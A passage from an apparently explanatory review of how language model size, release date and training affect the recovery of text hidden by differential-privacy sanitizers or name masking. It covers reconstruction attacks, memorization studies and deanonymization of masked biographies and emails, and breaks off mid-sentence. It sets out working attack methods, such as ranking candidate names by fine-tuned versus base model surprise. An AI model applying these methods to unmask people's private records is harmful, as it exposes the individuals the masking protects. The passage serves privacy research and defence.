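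For Gemma-2, the gain is within the noise at ε = 12 but not at ε = 8. The larger Gemma-2 model has only three times as many parameters as the smaller one, so the result at ε = 12 doesn't show that size matters less for Gemma. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) notes that the performance of similarly trained models grows only logarithmically with size, which means each doubling adds roughly the same amount. On that assumption, SUCC at ε = 12 rose by 2.9 points per doubling for both Gemma-2 and LLaMA-2 (from 7B to 70B), and by 4.5 for LLaMA-3. The experiment used 284 passages, which was probably too few to detect an effect of that size when the number of parameters only triples.

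The two Gemma models also differ in more than size. According to *Gemma 2*, Google trained the 27B model from scratch on 13 trillion tokens. It trained the 9B model on 8 trillion tokens by distillation, training it to match a larger model's probabilities for each next token. In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, distillation raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. Distillation may therefore have narrowed the gap between the 9B and 27B models, while the 27B model's extra training text may have widened it.

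The larger model may do better partly because it stores more facts. Before instruction tuning, the 27B model scored 83.7 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and the 9B model scored 76.6. Restoring the name of a concert hall or broadcaster that the noise has removed requires the same kind of knowledge.

### Release date and commercial models

The two 70B LLaMA models are the same size but were released nine months apart. SUCC was higher with the newer model, rising from 72.18 to 82.39 percent at ε = 12 and from 44.01 to 59.51 percent at ε = 8. These gains are at least as large as those LLaMA-2 made from a tenfold increase in size. The newer 8B model scored close to the older 70B model, with 68.31 against 72.18 percent at ε = 12 and 51.06 against 44.01 percent at ε = 8, and neither difference is statistically clear.

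Release date is only a proxy for whatever the developer changed between models. Meta trained LLaMA-3 on far more text than LLaMA-2, so the newer model may be better at interpreting the garbled passages, or its training data may have included the Wikipedia articles and related pages more often.

The commercial versions all date from January to June 2024, a span of less than five months. The clearest change over time is in Anthropic's Sonnet line, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Sonnet by 8.1 points at ε = 12 and by 19.0 at ε = 8. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore level with Claude 3 Opus, the most expensive Claude 3 model. The GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o versions are a month apart, and the difference between their scores was within the noise at both settings.

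Release date cannot explain the largest gap among the commercial models. The three Claude 3 models have version names dated within about a week of each other, yet SUCC at ε = 12 ranged from 64.44 percent for Haiku to 92.96 percent for Opus. Pang and colleagues observe that SCORE, their rating of how well the key information matches, tends to rise with a model's size or price. Opus may well have done better because it is bigger, but a high price could also reflect other differences between the models.

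Commercial models took the top five places for SUCC at ε = 12, but LLaMA-3 70B matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on both SUCC and recall, and five of the seven open-weight models had a higher SUCC than Haiku. The top models differ more in recall than in SUCC, which has little room to rise above 90 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 2.8 points on SUCC and by almost 10 on recall. An attacker limited to downloaded models would have recovered at most 32 percent of the lost details in an average passage, compared with 57 percent for the best commercial model.

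### Where the larger or newer model did worse

LLaMA-2 13B succeeded on fewer passages than the 7B version, with 152 against 178 at ε = 12 and 52 against 109 at ε = 8. The gap at ε = 8 in particular is far too large to be chance. Pang and colleagues suspect a problem with their prompt, and they also point to an online forum where users discuss the 13B model doing worse than the 7B on some measures.

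The prompt is a credible explanation. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) reports that small changes to a prompt's format, with its meaning unchanged, moved LLaMA-2 13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so the paper questions comparing models with a single fixed format. Pang and colleagues adjusted the prompt for different models, but they report only one result per model and setting. Each model's best result from several prompts would be a fairer measure of what a determined attacker could achieve.

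The results against DP-Prompt, which paraphrases the whole text, also suggest that the 13B model was responding differently rather than just having less knowledge. At T = 1.0, its SUCC was 12.32 percent, almost twice the 7B model's 6.69 percent, but its SCORE was 6.98 out of 10, compared with 9.01 for the 7B model. The 7B model probably stayed close to the paraphrase, which keeps SCORE high and SUCC low, while the 13B model rewrote it more freely, adding some correct details and losing others.

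GPT-4o's poor results against paraphrasing probably have a similar cause. Its SUCC was 8.80 percent at T = 1.0, compared with 20.42 percent for GPT-4 Turbo, and it was also well behind at the two higher temperatures. Yet its SCORE was slightly higher, at 9.42 against 9.26. GPT-4o apparently added less because the paraphrase was already fluent and contained most of the facts.

At ε = 4, few attempts succeeded. Claude 3 Opus had the highest success rate, at 11.97 percent, and twelve of the fourteen models stayed below 9 percent. Larger models no longer did better than smaller ones within the LLaMA families. LLaMA-3 8B succeeded on 23 passages and the 70B version on 17, while the smallest and largest LLaMA-2 models succeeded on ten each.

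### Smaller models with known training data

Pang and colleagues also tested nine smaller open-weight models whose developers have disclosed the training data. They fine-tuned these models (trained them further) on pairs of scrambled and original text, rather than only prompting them. This is a useful check on the effect of size, because every model is trained on the task and no result depends on how well a model follows an unfamiliar instruction.

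The table gives SUCC at ε = 8 for two families, OPT from Meta and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The first three columns each cover 1,000 test passages, from Wikipedia, Enron emails and general web pages respectively. The last column covers the newer WikiMIA passages, which the models could not have seen in training.

| Model | Wikipedia | Enron emails | Web pages | Unseen Wikipedia |
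|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 21.1 | 20.9 | 8.6 | 24.4 |
| OPT 1.3B | 48.5 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 43.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 51.8 | 38.6 | 21.9 | 45.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 35.9 | 26.4 | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 40.2 | 21.5 | 14.6 | 35.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 34.5 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 30.6 |

OPT improved with size on every set, but nearly all of the gain came between 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The next model was five times larger and scored only 1.6 to 4 points higher, differences small enough to be noise. The noise is larger for the unseen passages because there were fewer of them. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that WikiMIA has 542 passages of this length, and subtracting the 284 older ones leaves 258. Still, the jump from 24.4 to 43.8 percent on unseen text is much too large to be chance, and the larger model could not have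 achieved it by remembering the passages.

The Pythia models should give the cleaner test of size, because Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) trained them all on the same data in the same order to let researchers isolate the effect of scale. On Wikipedia, the largest model did no better than the smallest (34.5 against 35.9 percent). On the emails it did somewhat better (30.8 against 26.4 percent), and the gap was wider at ε = 12 (56.3 against 46.4 percent).

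The ε = 12 results for Pythia 6.9B on Wikipedia and web pages are unreliable. The paper reports the same SUCC, recall and precision for both sets (49.40, 12.46 and 13.90), so one row is probably a copying error. The Wikipedia results also show no improvement at ε = 8, so that finding doesn't depend on the ε = 12 row.

The email results also suggest that a model can recover names from emails that were not in its original training data. Pang and colleagues list the Enron emails as training data for all these models, but *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) names the parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, that were used to train OPT, and the emails are not among them. OPT 6.7B nevertheless scored higher on the emails than Pythia 6.9B, whose training on the Pile did include them. In one example, the scrambled email kept the first names Steven, Jeff and Sandra, and OPT 6.7B restored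 all three missing surnames. It most likely learned them during fine-tuning, from other emails by the same group of colleagues. An attacker with a stack of a company's old emails could do the same, even with a model not previously trained on any of them.

Model family sometimes mattered more than size. On Wikipedia, OPT 1.3B scored 48.5 percent, while Pythia 6.9B, which has five times as many parameters, scored 34.5 percent. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia and OPT models of equal size perform about equally well on standard benchmarks, so general ability probably doesn't explain the difference. Pang and colleagues don't explain it, but OPT may have responded better to the fine-tuning.

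## How noise limits what any model can recover

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on how far a scrambled word can shift an attacker's beliefs about the original, and the limit is the same for models of every size. The guarantee doesn't limit the attacker's prior, which is what the attacker believes about the original word before seeing the scrambled version. A better model can therefore recover more without breaking the guarantee, because its prior is more accurate. Masking tools don't provide this guarantee.

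### From the guarantee to the attacker's odds

The guarantee behind MadLib, the word-by-word method in the Wikipedia experiment, is a form of metric differential privacy. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, apply the same idea to anything with a measure of distance, including locations. Written as a ratio, MadLib's guarantee is

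Pr(y | w) / Pr(y | w′) ≤ e^(ε · d(w, w′)),

where w and w′ are two possible originals, y is the published word and d is the distance between the originals.

An attacker wants the reverse, the probability of each original given the published word. Bayes' rule supplies it:

Pr(w | y) / Pr(w′ | y) = [Pr(y | w) / Pr(y | w′)] × [Pr(w) / Pr(w′)].

The last bracket is the odds before seeing y. The guarantee caps the bracket before it, so seeing y multiplies the odds by at most e^(ε · d). Swapping w and w′ shows that it also multiplies them by at least e^(−ε · d).

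If ε is 8 and the two candidates are 0.25 apart, the factor is e², or about 7.4. The table shows, in percent, how this affects an attacker choosing between the two.

| Belief in a candidate before | Highest possible belief after | Lowest possible belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| 90 | 98.5 | 54.9 |
| 99 | 99.9 | 93.1 |

An attacker with no initial preference between two candidates can become at most 88 percent certain. If the context already favors one candidate by 99 to 1, the odds can rise to about 731 to 1, or over 99.8 percent certainty, and even the most misleading output would leave this attacker 93 percent certain. More candidates make the task harder. If there are twenty equally likely words, and the other nineteen are all at a distance of 0.25 from the true one, certainty cannot exceed 28 percent.

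Oya, Troncoso and Pérez-González (2017), in *Is Geo-Indistinguishability What You Are Looking for?*, restate the guarantee as a minimum chance that the attacker is wrong. If two places are equally likely beforehand, that chance is at least 1/(1 + e^(ε · d)). If one is more likely, the guarantee sets no minimum. They also show that the standard method has to report a location that is 1 kilometer off on average to keep an attacker at most 60 percent sure which of two places up to 200 meters apart is the true one. According to *Optimal Geo-Indistinguishable Mechanisms for Location Privacy* (2014), no useful method can keep the leak small for every set of beliefs an attacker might start with.

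The cap describes the worst case, and a typical output reveals much less. At ε = 8, MadLib moves a word's point by 6.25 on average in a 50-dimensional space. Most directions in such a space lead neither towards nor away from any particular other word, so a move of length r typically changes the odds by a factor of roughly

e^(ε · (√(r² + d²) − r)).

For two words at a distance of 1, this is about 2, although the guarantee would allow nearly 3,000. For two words at a distance of 5, it is over a million. MadLib's output can therefore hide the exact word but still reveal the general subject.

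### How context sharpens the prior

MadLib adds noise to each word separately, so the rest of the scrambled text is further evidence about any one word. If c stands for that scrambled context, then

Pr(w | y, c) is proportional to Pr(y | w) × Pr(w | c).

The guarantee for this word limits only the influence of the first factor. The second factor depends on how well the attacker can interpret damaged text, and better language models do this better.

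Feyisetan and colleagues prove that the distances add up over a whole text. If two versions of a passage differ in ten words, each pair 0.25 apart, then at ε = 8 the odds between the versions can change by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. A passage about Denmark differs from one about Sweden in its cities, its broadcaster and its currency, and each of these scrambled words provides a little evidence about which country it is. Feyisetan and colleagues assumed that each user submits a single word, and did not try to extend the protection to everything a user writes.

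*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using a family of ten who are either all susceptible to a disease or all not. Each answers a survey through a device that sometimes changes the answer. A single answer reveals little, but the ten together reveal a lot because they all answer effectively the same question.

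They then use this weakness to hide rare words while keeping common ones recoverable. Common words have many internal patterns and fit their context, so a model should be able to repair them after scrambling, while a rare surname has few such patterns and should stay hidden. Their method keeps each character with probability e^ε / (93 + e^ε) and otherwise replaces it with one of the 93 other printable characters. This is ordinary differential privacy applied to single characters, so its ε values are not comparable with MadLib's. In one example, a model restored "cbrr/MpondenXe" to "correspondence", but when the noise changed "Harlan" to "W_rlan", the model guessed "Halld".

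The table shows how many words GPT-4o mini restored in 1,304 medical records. The second column is the calculated chance that the scrambling leaves a random six-character word unchanged. All figures except ε are percentages.

| ε per character | Random word unchanged | Sensitive words restored | Other words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 17.9 |
| 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 42.9 |
| 5.5 | 14.5 | 17.9 | 70.0 |
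| 6.0 | 28.8 | 33.9 | 83.1 |
| 7.0 | 61.4 | 74.1 | 92.5 |

The model did little better than chance on sensitive words. A second attempt at restoration raised the share recovered at ε = 5.5 only from 17.9 to 19.3 percent. Llama-3.1 8B also stayed close to chance, as did both models on a sample of 10,000 Enron emails.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues expect famous names such as Barack Obama to be easier to restore, because they appear often in models' training data. How rare a name is depends on that data, so a larger model might recognize names that these two small ones did not, but the researchers did not test this.

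*SpliTEE* (2026), which describes a system for running language models privately, reports a test with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. An attack first reconstructed users' prompts from values computed inside a model, and GPT-5.4 then tried to repair the reconstructed text. Without added noise, GPT-5.4 raised the share of correct tokens from 71.8 to 89.2 percent. When noise was added, it recovered no substantial information.

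### The best possible attack

Tong and colleagues worked out the best strategy for an attacker who knows exactly how the sanitizer chooses its replacements. Without context, the attacker should guess the original x with the highest value of

Pr(y | x) × Pr(x).

An attacker cannot do better than always guessing the most probable candidate given the scrambled word y. However they divide their guesses, their chance of success is a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities given y, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. To use context, the attacker also weights each candidate by the probability of the surrounding scrambled words given that candidate.

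Suppose the published word is "river" and the original was either "lake" or "fjord". The sanitizer turns "lake" into "river" 10 percent of the time and "fjord" into "river" 30 percent of the time, but "lake" is six times as common. Multiplying each rate by the word's relative frequency gives a score of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 for "lake" and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for "fjord", so the attacker should guess "lake". If the surrounding words are four times as likely to appear around "fjord" as around "lake", the score for "fjord" rises to 1.2 and it becomes the better guess.

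Tong and colleagues use these rules to calculate the share of words that an ideal attack would recover against each sanitizer. Without context, this share is a true upper limit for an attacker who knows only the sanitizer and how common each word is. With context, it is only an estimate, because nobody can calculate the exact probability of a whole scrambled context. Tong and colleagues instead shortlist the best candidates without context and use BERT, a language model from 2018, to choose the one that fits. A model that uses context better than BERT could exceed this estimate, and they say that finding the exact limit is an open problem.

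A real attacker doesn't know the true word frequencies, so the practical versions, called Bayesian attacks, estimate them from 1,000 other sentences of the same kind. The attack with context also trains BERT on 100 scrambled versions of each of these sentences. A word that never appears in the sample would otherwise have a prior of zero, so the attacks give every word a small extra probability.

They tested two sanitizers, SanText+ and CusText+. Both replace a word with one from a list of candidates, favoring those closest in meaning. CusText+ uses lists of 20 words by default, while the list for SanText+ had more than 15,000 on the film reviews. The target texts were 20,000 sentences from each of four collections: film reviews, news, questions paired with paragraphs, and Yelp reviews. The table gives the percentage of words that the practical attack without context recovered from SanText+.

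| ε | Film reviews | Questions and paragraphs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 22.3 |
| 2.8 | 65.0 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| 3.2 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 89.4 |

The prior made a clear difference. Without the small extra probability for unseen words, the 84.3 percent for film reviews fell to 68.2 percent. In another test, the Bayesian attacks on the questions and paragraphs used word frequencies from film reviews and did only about as well as earlier methods.

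Context added little when the noise was light. On film reviews sanitized by CusText+ at ε = 4, the attack recovered 47.0 percent of words when it considered only the top candidate, effectively ignoring context. With ten candidates and context, it recovered 50.3 percent, close to the estimated limit of 52.5 percent. The best earlier attack recovered about 34 percent. Taking context into account raised the estimated limit by 5 percent in this setting, compared with 30.1 percent for SanText+ at the stricter ε = 2. The two sanitizers' ε values may not be comparable, but the pattern makes sense because an attacker relies more on context when the scrambled word provides less information about the original.

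Personal names were also vulnerable. On Yelp reviews at ε = 1, the estimated maximum success rate for recovering names with context was almost twice the success rate of an earlier attack using BERT.

None of this tests the effect of model size, because BERT was the only language model used in the Bayesian attacks. The theory suggests that a larger model could judge context better than BERT and improve on word frequencies counted from 1,000 sentences. It cannot change Pr(y | x), which the sanitizer sets.

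### Four chat models against the same noise

Meisenbacher and colleagues criticized Tong and colleagues for testing only two closely related sanitizers and for not using modern chat models. Their own experiment covered SanText+, MadLib, Mahalanobis and 1-Diffractor. Mahalanobis reshapes MadLib's noise so that words with few close neighbors change more often. The 1-Diffractor method arranges the vocabulary in a line and moves each word along it.

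Every text in a collection had the same total privacy budget. The Enron emails average 77 words, so a setting of ε = 10 per word gives each email a total of 770. A 154-word email then gets only 5 per word, while a 38-word email gets about 20, so short emails have much less protection per word.

The table shows how similar in meaning the emails were to the originals after MadLib and after each model's reconstruction, where 1 is a perfect match.

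| ε | MadLib output | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| 20 | 0.817 | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.818 |

The noise level affected similarity far more than the choice of model did. Reducing the noise from ε = 1 to ε = 20 raised similarity by more than 0.6, while the best and worst models differed by at most 0.014 at any one setting. Because similarity is measured over the whole text, it could miss a recovered name or phone number.

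The models differed more on posts from a mental health forum. At ε = 1, MadLib's output had a similarity of 0.079, which GPT-4o mini raised to 0.199 and Llama to 0.408. But Llama's higher similarity didn't make the posts easier to match to their originals. Meisenbacher and colleagues ranked all the processed posts by similarity to each original and noted where the matching one came. An average rank of 0 means that the matching post was always the closest, and random ordering would give about 0.5. Llama's reconstructions scored 0.413, no better than the 0.410 of the scrambled posts. Llama had probably relied on its prior to write generic posts about mental health, which resemble everything on the forum, without recovering what each person wrote.

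The experiment can't show whether larger models recover more. Meisenbacher and colleagues deliberately left out small models, and the two open-weight models come from different families. They describe the open-weight models as smaller than the two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of those models.

### Why heavy noise leads to wrong details

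At low ε, most of the details in a scrambled text are false, and the models tended to build on them. In the email about a weekend in Bolinas, the writer also worried that Karen might be uncomfortable. SanText+ at ε = 1 changed "karen" to "cotswolds" and "uncomfortable" to "controlling". GPT-4o mini then wrote about overcrowding in the Cotswolds, an English region popular with tourists. This can also happen with less noise. At ε = 3, the writer's Saturday class became a "terrible headache" suffered by someone called Hannibal, because the scrambled text contained "hannibal" and "headache".

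An ideal attacker would weigh each word by how likely the sanitizer was to produce it. At very low ε, almost any original could have led to "cotswolds", so an attacker should give that word almost no weight. The prompt gave GPT-4o mini no such probabilities, and it asked for a coherent text in which some words might stay the same. GPT-4o mini apparently treated too many false words as clues. At higher ε, more of the words in the sanitized text are correct, and the same approach recovers more of the original.

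### Reconstruction as a defense

Meisenbacher and colleagues suggest that data owners use this tendency to protect their texts. The owner sanitizes the texts at a fairly low ε, has several models reconstruct them, measures the privacy and usefulness of each result, and publishes the version with the best balance. The reconstruction reads better than the scrambled text. It also hides the original length, which word-by-word methods preserve.

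The extra step does not weaken the formal guarantee. Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, meaning that anything computed from a protected output alone is at least as protected as that output. This also applies to an attacker's reconstructions, so a successful attack does not prove that the guarantee failed.

The clearest benefit came in a test on Yelp reviews by ten authors. An attacker trained a program to recognize the authors from reviews treated the same way as the targets. On untreated reviews, such a program was right 95 percent of the time. The table shows the attacker's success rate, in percent, on reviews treated with MadLib.

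| ε | MadLib only | MadLib, then GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5 | 25.6 |
| 10 | 76.0 | 50.6 |
| 20 | 84.0 | 76.5 |

The results were less consistent against an attacker who had trained only on untreated text. On reviews treated with 1-Diffractor at its strictest setting, this attacker's success rate rose from 46.9 to 59.1 percent after GPT-4o mini reconstructed them. The reconstruction probably made the reviews look more like the untreated text the attacker had trained on, and it could do this without adding any information about the authors. An attacker who adapts to the treatment is therefore a better test of how much information about the authors remains in the text.

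The defense also makes the text less useful. Meisenbacher and colleagues score the trade-off as the share of usefulness that remains minus the share of the attacker's success that remains. For MadLib at ε = 1, GPT-4o mini raised this score from 0.20 to 0.70 against the adapted attacker. But they measure usefulness here by how well a program tells positive reviews from negative ones, and most of the reviews are positive. After treatment, the program did about as well as it would have by always answering "positive". They say they corrected for this, but the published scores match the formula without the correction. With it, almost no usefulness would remain before or after reconstruction. On the mental health posts, accuracy at identifying the type of problem fell from 63.4 to 53.5 percent after GPT-4o mini reconstructed MadLib's output at ε = 1.

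Post-processing also requires the reconstruction to use no information about the original except the sanitized text. A model trained on the original may not meet this condition. Pang and colleagues used passages that their models had probably seen in training, and the models restored many lost details. A data owner who cleans up sanitized text with such a model could restore details that the noise was meant to hide.

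## Masked names in documents the model may have read

A mask removes a name completely, so unlike a scrambled word it gives no hint of the original. An attacker has only the surrounding text and whatever the model has already learned. In the best-known attacks on masked text, the model had trained on the originals or on other texts about the same people, or the researchers gave it news articles containing the names. Some success rates are high, with GPT-3.5, for example, naming the right celebrity from 72.6 percent of masked descriptions. But these results are little evidence of how well the attacks would work on masked text that was never public.

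### Models trained on the unmasked originals

Suppose a company trains an email assistant on its employees' messages and also shares a masked copy of them. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) tested whether someone with the masked copy could use such a model to recover the masked text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. Then they masked the same texts and tried to recover people's names.

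GPT-2 writes from left to right, so a simple continuation ignores everything after the gap. The attack uses the text on both sides:

1. A public model fills any other masks in the passage with plausible words.
2. The fine-tuned model continues the text before the gap many times, and a tagging program collects up to 64 candidate names.
3. The attacker puts each candidate into the gap and picks the one that gives the whole passage the lowest perplexity.

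Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a passage of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)).

The attacker needs token probabilities to calculate this, so a chat window that shows only replies is not enough. The table gives the percentage of names recovered.

| GPT-2 version | Parameters | Court rulings | Emails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
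| Small | 124 million | 2.25 | 6.29 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 355 million | 3.36 | 7.26 | 1.31 |
| Large | 774 million | 18.27 | 12.68 | 1.69 |
| XL | 1.56 billion | 13.11 | 15.25 | 6.40 |

Larger models usually recovered more names, but on the court rulings XL did worse than Large. Lukas and colleagues don't explain why. They trained each model until its predictions on held-out text stopped improving, so XL may have gone through the rulings fewer times.

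The attack often failed because the right name was not among the candidates. When the attacker had a list of 100 names that included the right one, GPT-2 Large picked it 70 percent of the time for the rulings and 50 percent for the emails, compared with 1 percent for random guessing. A staff directory would therefore make the attack much stronger.

These scores mostly measure what the models memorized during fine-tuning, because Lukas and colleagues left out every name that GPT-2 could predict before fine-tuning. Their example of a predictable name is one masked in the greeting of an email that mentions the homepage johndoe.com.

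After fine-tuning on masked rulings, GPT-2 Large recovered 0 percent of the names, and its success at picking the right name from a list of 100 fell to 1 percent, the same as chance. Masking before training therefore stopped this attack, but this doesn't prove that masked text is safe in general. The test left out the names that were easiest to guess from context. The same tagging software both masked the names and counted the leaks, so any name it missed would not show up in the results.

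Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R.*, attacked newer models in the same situation. The title stands for "Recollect and Rank". The attacker asks the fine-tuned model 40 times to repeat the masked passage with the gaps filled, and collects the names, places, dates and other details it produces. The attacker then ranks these candidates by

L / (L_r + b),

where L is the fine-tuned model's average surprise at the text from the gap onwards, L_r is the same figure for the base model before fine-tuning, and b is a constant chosen for each model. The lowest value wins.

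Suppose the candidates for a missing town are "New York", with L = 2.0 and L_r = 2.2, and "Ashby", with L = 2.1 and L_r = 3.5. The fine-tuned model assigns New York a slightly higher probability, but so did the base model. Fine-tuning made Ashby far more likely, which suggests that the private text contained it. With b = 2, New York scores 0.48 and Ashby 0.38, so the attacker picks Ashby, which has the lower score.

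The next table compares this attack with directly prompting the model for the best candidate for a gap. The figures are percentages of all masked details, so they are not comparable with the GPT-2 results, which cover only names.

| Model and attack | Court rulings | Emails | Synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Recollect and Rank | 25.7 | 33.3 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Recollect and Rank | 14.8 | 20.6 | 26.5 |
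| Llama 3.1 8B, direct prompt | 6.1 | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, direct prompt | 3.6 | 2.1 | 10.7 |

The direct prompt needs only the model's replies. Recollect and Rank also needs token probabilities and a copy of the base model, although omitting the base model lowered scores by at most about a point. Meng and colleagues suspect that the direct prompt did badly because the models sometimes refused. The direct prompt also had no way to choose among many attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the token probabilities alone contribute.

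The 8B model did better than the 3B model with Recollect and Rank, especially on the rulings and emails. Meng and colleagues attribute this to larger models memorizing more. With the direct prompt, the 3B model did slightly better on the synthetic texts. An attacker who can see only a model's replies might therefore gain little from using a larger model, even if it has memorized more.

### How memorization grows with size

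In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured memorization by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested the GPT-Neo family, whose models range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile.

Each tenfold increase in GPT-Neo's size raised the share of memorized passages by 19 percentage points, or about 6 points per doubling. Larger models also predict text better in general, which could explain the increase, so Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. GPT-2's share did not grow with size, so GPT-Neo's increase must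 come mainly from memorization.

The 19-point figure comes from a sample that overrepresents passages repeated many times in the training data. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7 percent and the 125-million-parameter model 4 percent. A name that appears in a single document is therefore much less likely to be recovered than one repeated across hundreds of pages.

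Models also reproduce more memorized text when prompts are longer. The largest model completed 33 percent of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450. This may help an attacker with a masked document, because most of the original wording is still there. But filling gaps is a different task from continuing a passage. T5, a family of Google models trained to fill gaps, also memorized more as size increased, but its 3-billion-parameter version restored only 3.5 percent of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 53.6 percent of such passages.

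A larger model can memorize less than a smaller one from a different family. Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data, which partly overlapped with the Pile. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether the deduplication or the different mix of data explains the result.

### Celebrities and Wikipedia biographies

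A model can also name a masked person without having read the document, if it has read enough about that person elsewhere. *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation* (Patsakis and Lykousas, 2023) used 1,080 descriptions of 20 celebrities, written by participants in an earlier study. The tool Textwash had replaced names, places, dates and other details with tags. Patsakis and Lykousas deleted the tags and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for the most likely celebrity, using only its replies.

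The model was right 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.4 percent for people who had tried the same task in the earlier study. Allowing a second guess raised the model's score to 79.7 percent.

Some of this success came from flaws in the masking. Textwash had missed identifying words, including "Beckham" in descriptions of David Beckham and "Harry Potter" in those of Emma Watson. The descriptions also contained clues other than names, such as Cara Delevingne's eyebrows.

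Patsakis and Lykousas then replaced the tags with invented names, jobs, cities and numbers. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 didn't name any of the celebrities correctly. It repeated the false names or replied that the person seemed to be fictional. The researchers then wrote a new prompt, in which they warned the model about falsified details and told it to focus on things like career and achievements. With this prompt, it named 50.4 percent correctly at the first guess, which showed that the invented details had seemed to give complete protection only because the first prompt was poor.

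GPT-3.5 listed the identifying words in the originals of the 784 descriptions whose subjects it had already identified. After Patsakis and Lykousas deleted those words, it still named the celebrity in 58.5 percent of them. Ochs and Habernal give this figure, rounded to 59 percent, as the main result, but the main result comes from a different test.

A model that recognizes the person can often fill in the other gaps too. In an example from the preprint *Man vs the machine* (2023), a model replaced 20 of 23 tags correctly. Two of the three errors were in the names of companies that a celebrity had advertised for. The original named Vogue and Chanel, but the model filled in Burberry and Lancôme, which she had also worked for. The model probably drew on general knowledge of her career, since it could not have copied these names from the description.

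Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, ran a broader test on 10,000 Wikipedia biographies. They masked only the person's name, so the biography of Abraham Lincoln still mentioned the 16th president and his assassination in 1865. Each model saw the first 1,000 characters of a paraphrased biography and had five guesses. The score for each biography is

0.35 × (any part of the name matches) + 0.65 × (the last name matches),

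where each bracket is 1 or 0. "Max Orwell" gets full credit for George Orwell. Always guessing the most common English names gives an average score of 0.04.

GPT-4 had the highest average, 0.65, followed by GPT-3.5 with 0.46. The best open-weight model, the 13-billion-parameter mT0, scored 0.31. Larger models did better within most families, but the gains usually became small at around 3 billion parameters. Google's Flan-T5 rose from 0.23 at 80 million parameters to 0.29 at 3 billion, and then only to 0.30 at 11 billion. BLOOMZ, another open-weight family, scored 0.29 with 7.1 billion parameters and 0.24 with 176 billion. GPT-4's much higher score isn't reliable evidence about the effect of size, because its listed size of about 1.8 trillion parameters is only a rumor.

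Instruction tuning often made a larger difference than size.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE 3B | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| BLOOM 1.1B | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| T5 3B | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The smallest instruction-tuned BLOOM model beat an untuned one more than six times its size. Nyffenegger and colleagues argue that both versions of a model contain the same knowledge, but the tuned one is more likely to follow the instructions. Pythia shows the same problem, scoring no more than 0.02 at any size even though its training data includes Wikipedia. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorized the answer.

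Most models also improved strongly with more text, up to about 2,000 characters, and then leveled off. The exact wording mattered less, as five of the better models averaged 0.29 on the original text and 0.27 on the paraphrases. Some of that drop probably came from facts lost in paraphrasing. The models seem to have relied mainly on facts about the person, so checking whether a particular document was in the training data would miss much of the risk.

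### Court rulings and news articles

Language models had almost no success with real court rulings. Nyffenegger and colleagues collected 7,673 rulings from 2019 by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff mask names with the help of software. Only the court knows who the people are, so it checked the plausible guesses. Most of the models were small and trained on legal texts or Swiss news, and only GPT-4 and mT0 were also used in the Wikipedia test. Two of the legal models identified one person, and the others identified nobody. GPT-4 was given only 50 of the rulings and mostly answered that it didn't know. Nyffenegger and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it not to guess, so this is weak evidence that it could not name anyone.

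They then chose seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand, using details such as file numbers and sentences reported in the press. For each ruling they gathered about 100 newspaper articles on the case, and they added 1,000 unrelated ones. The attack worked as follows:

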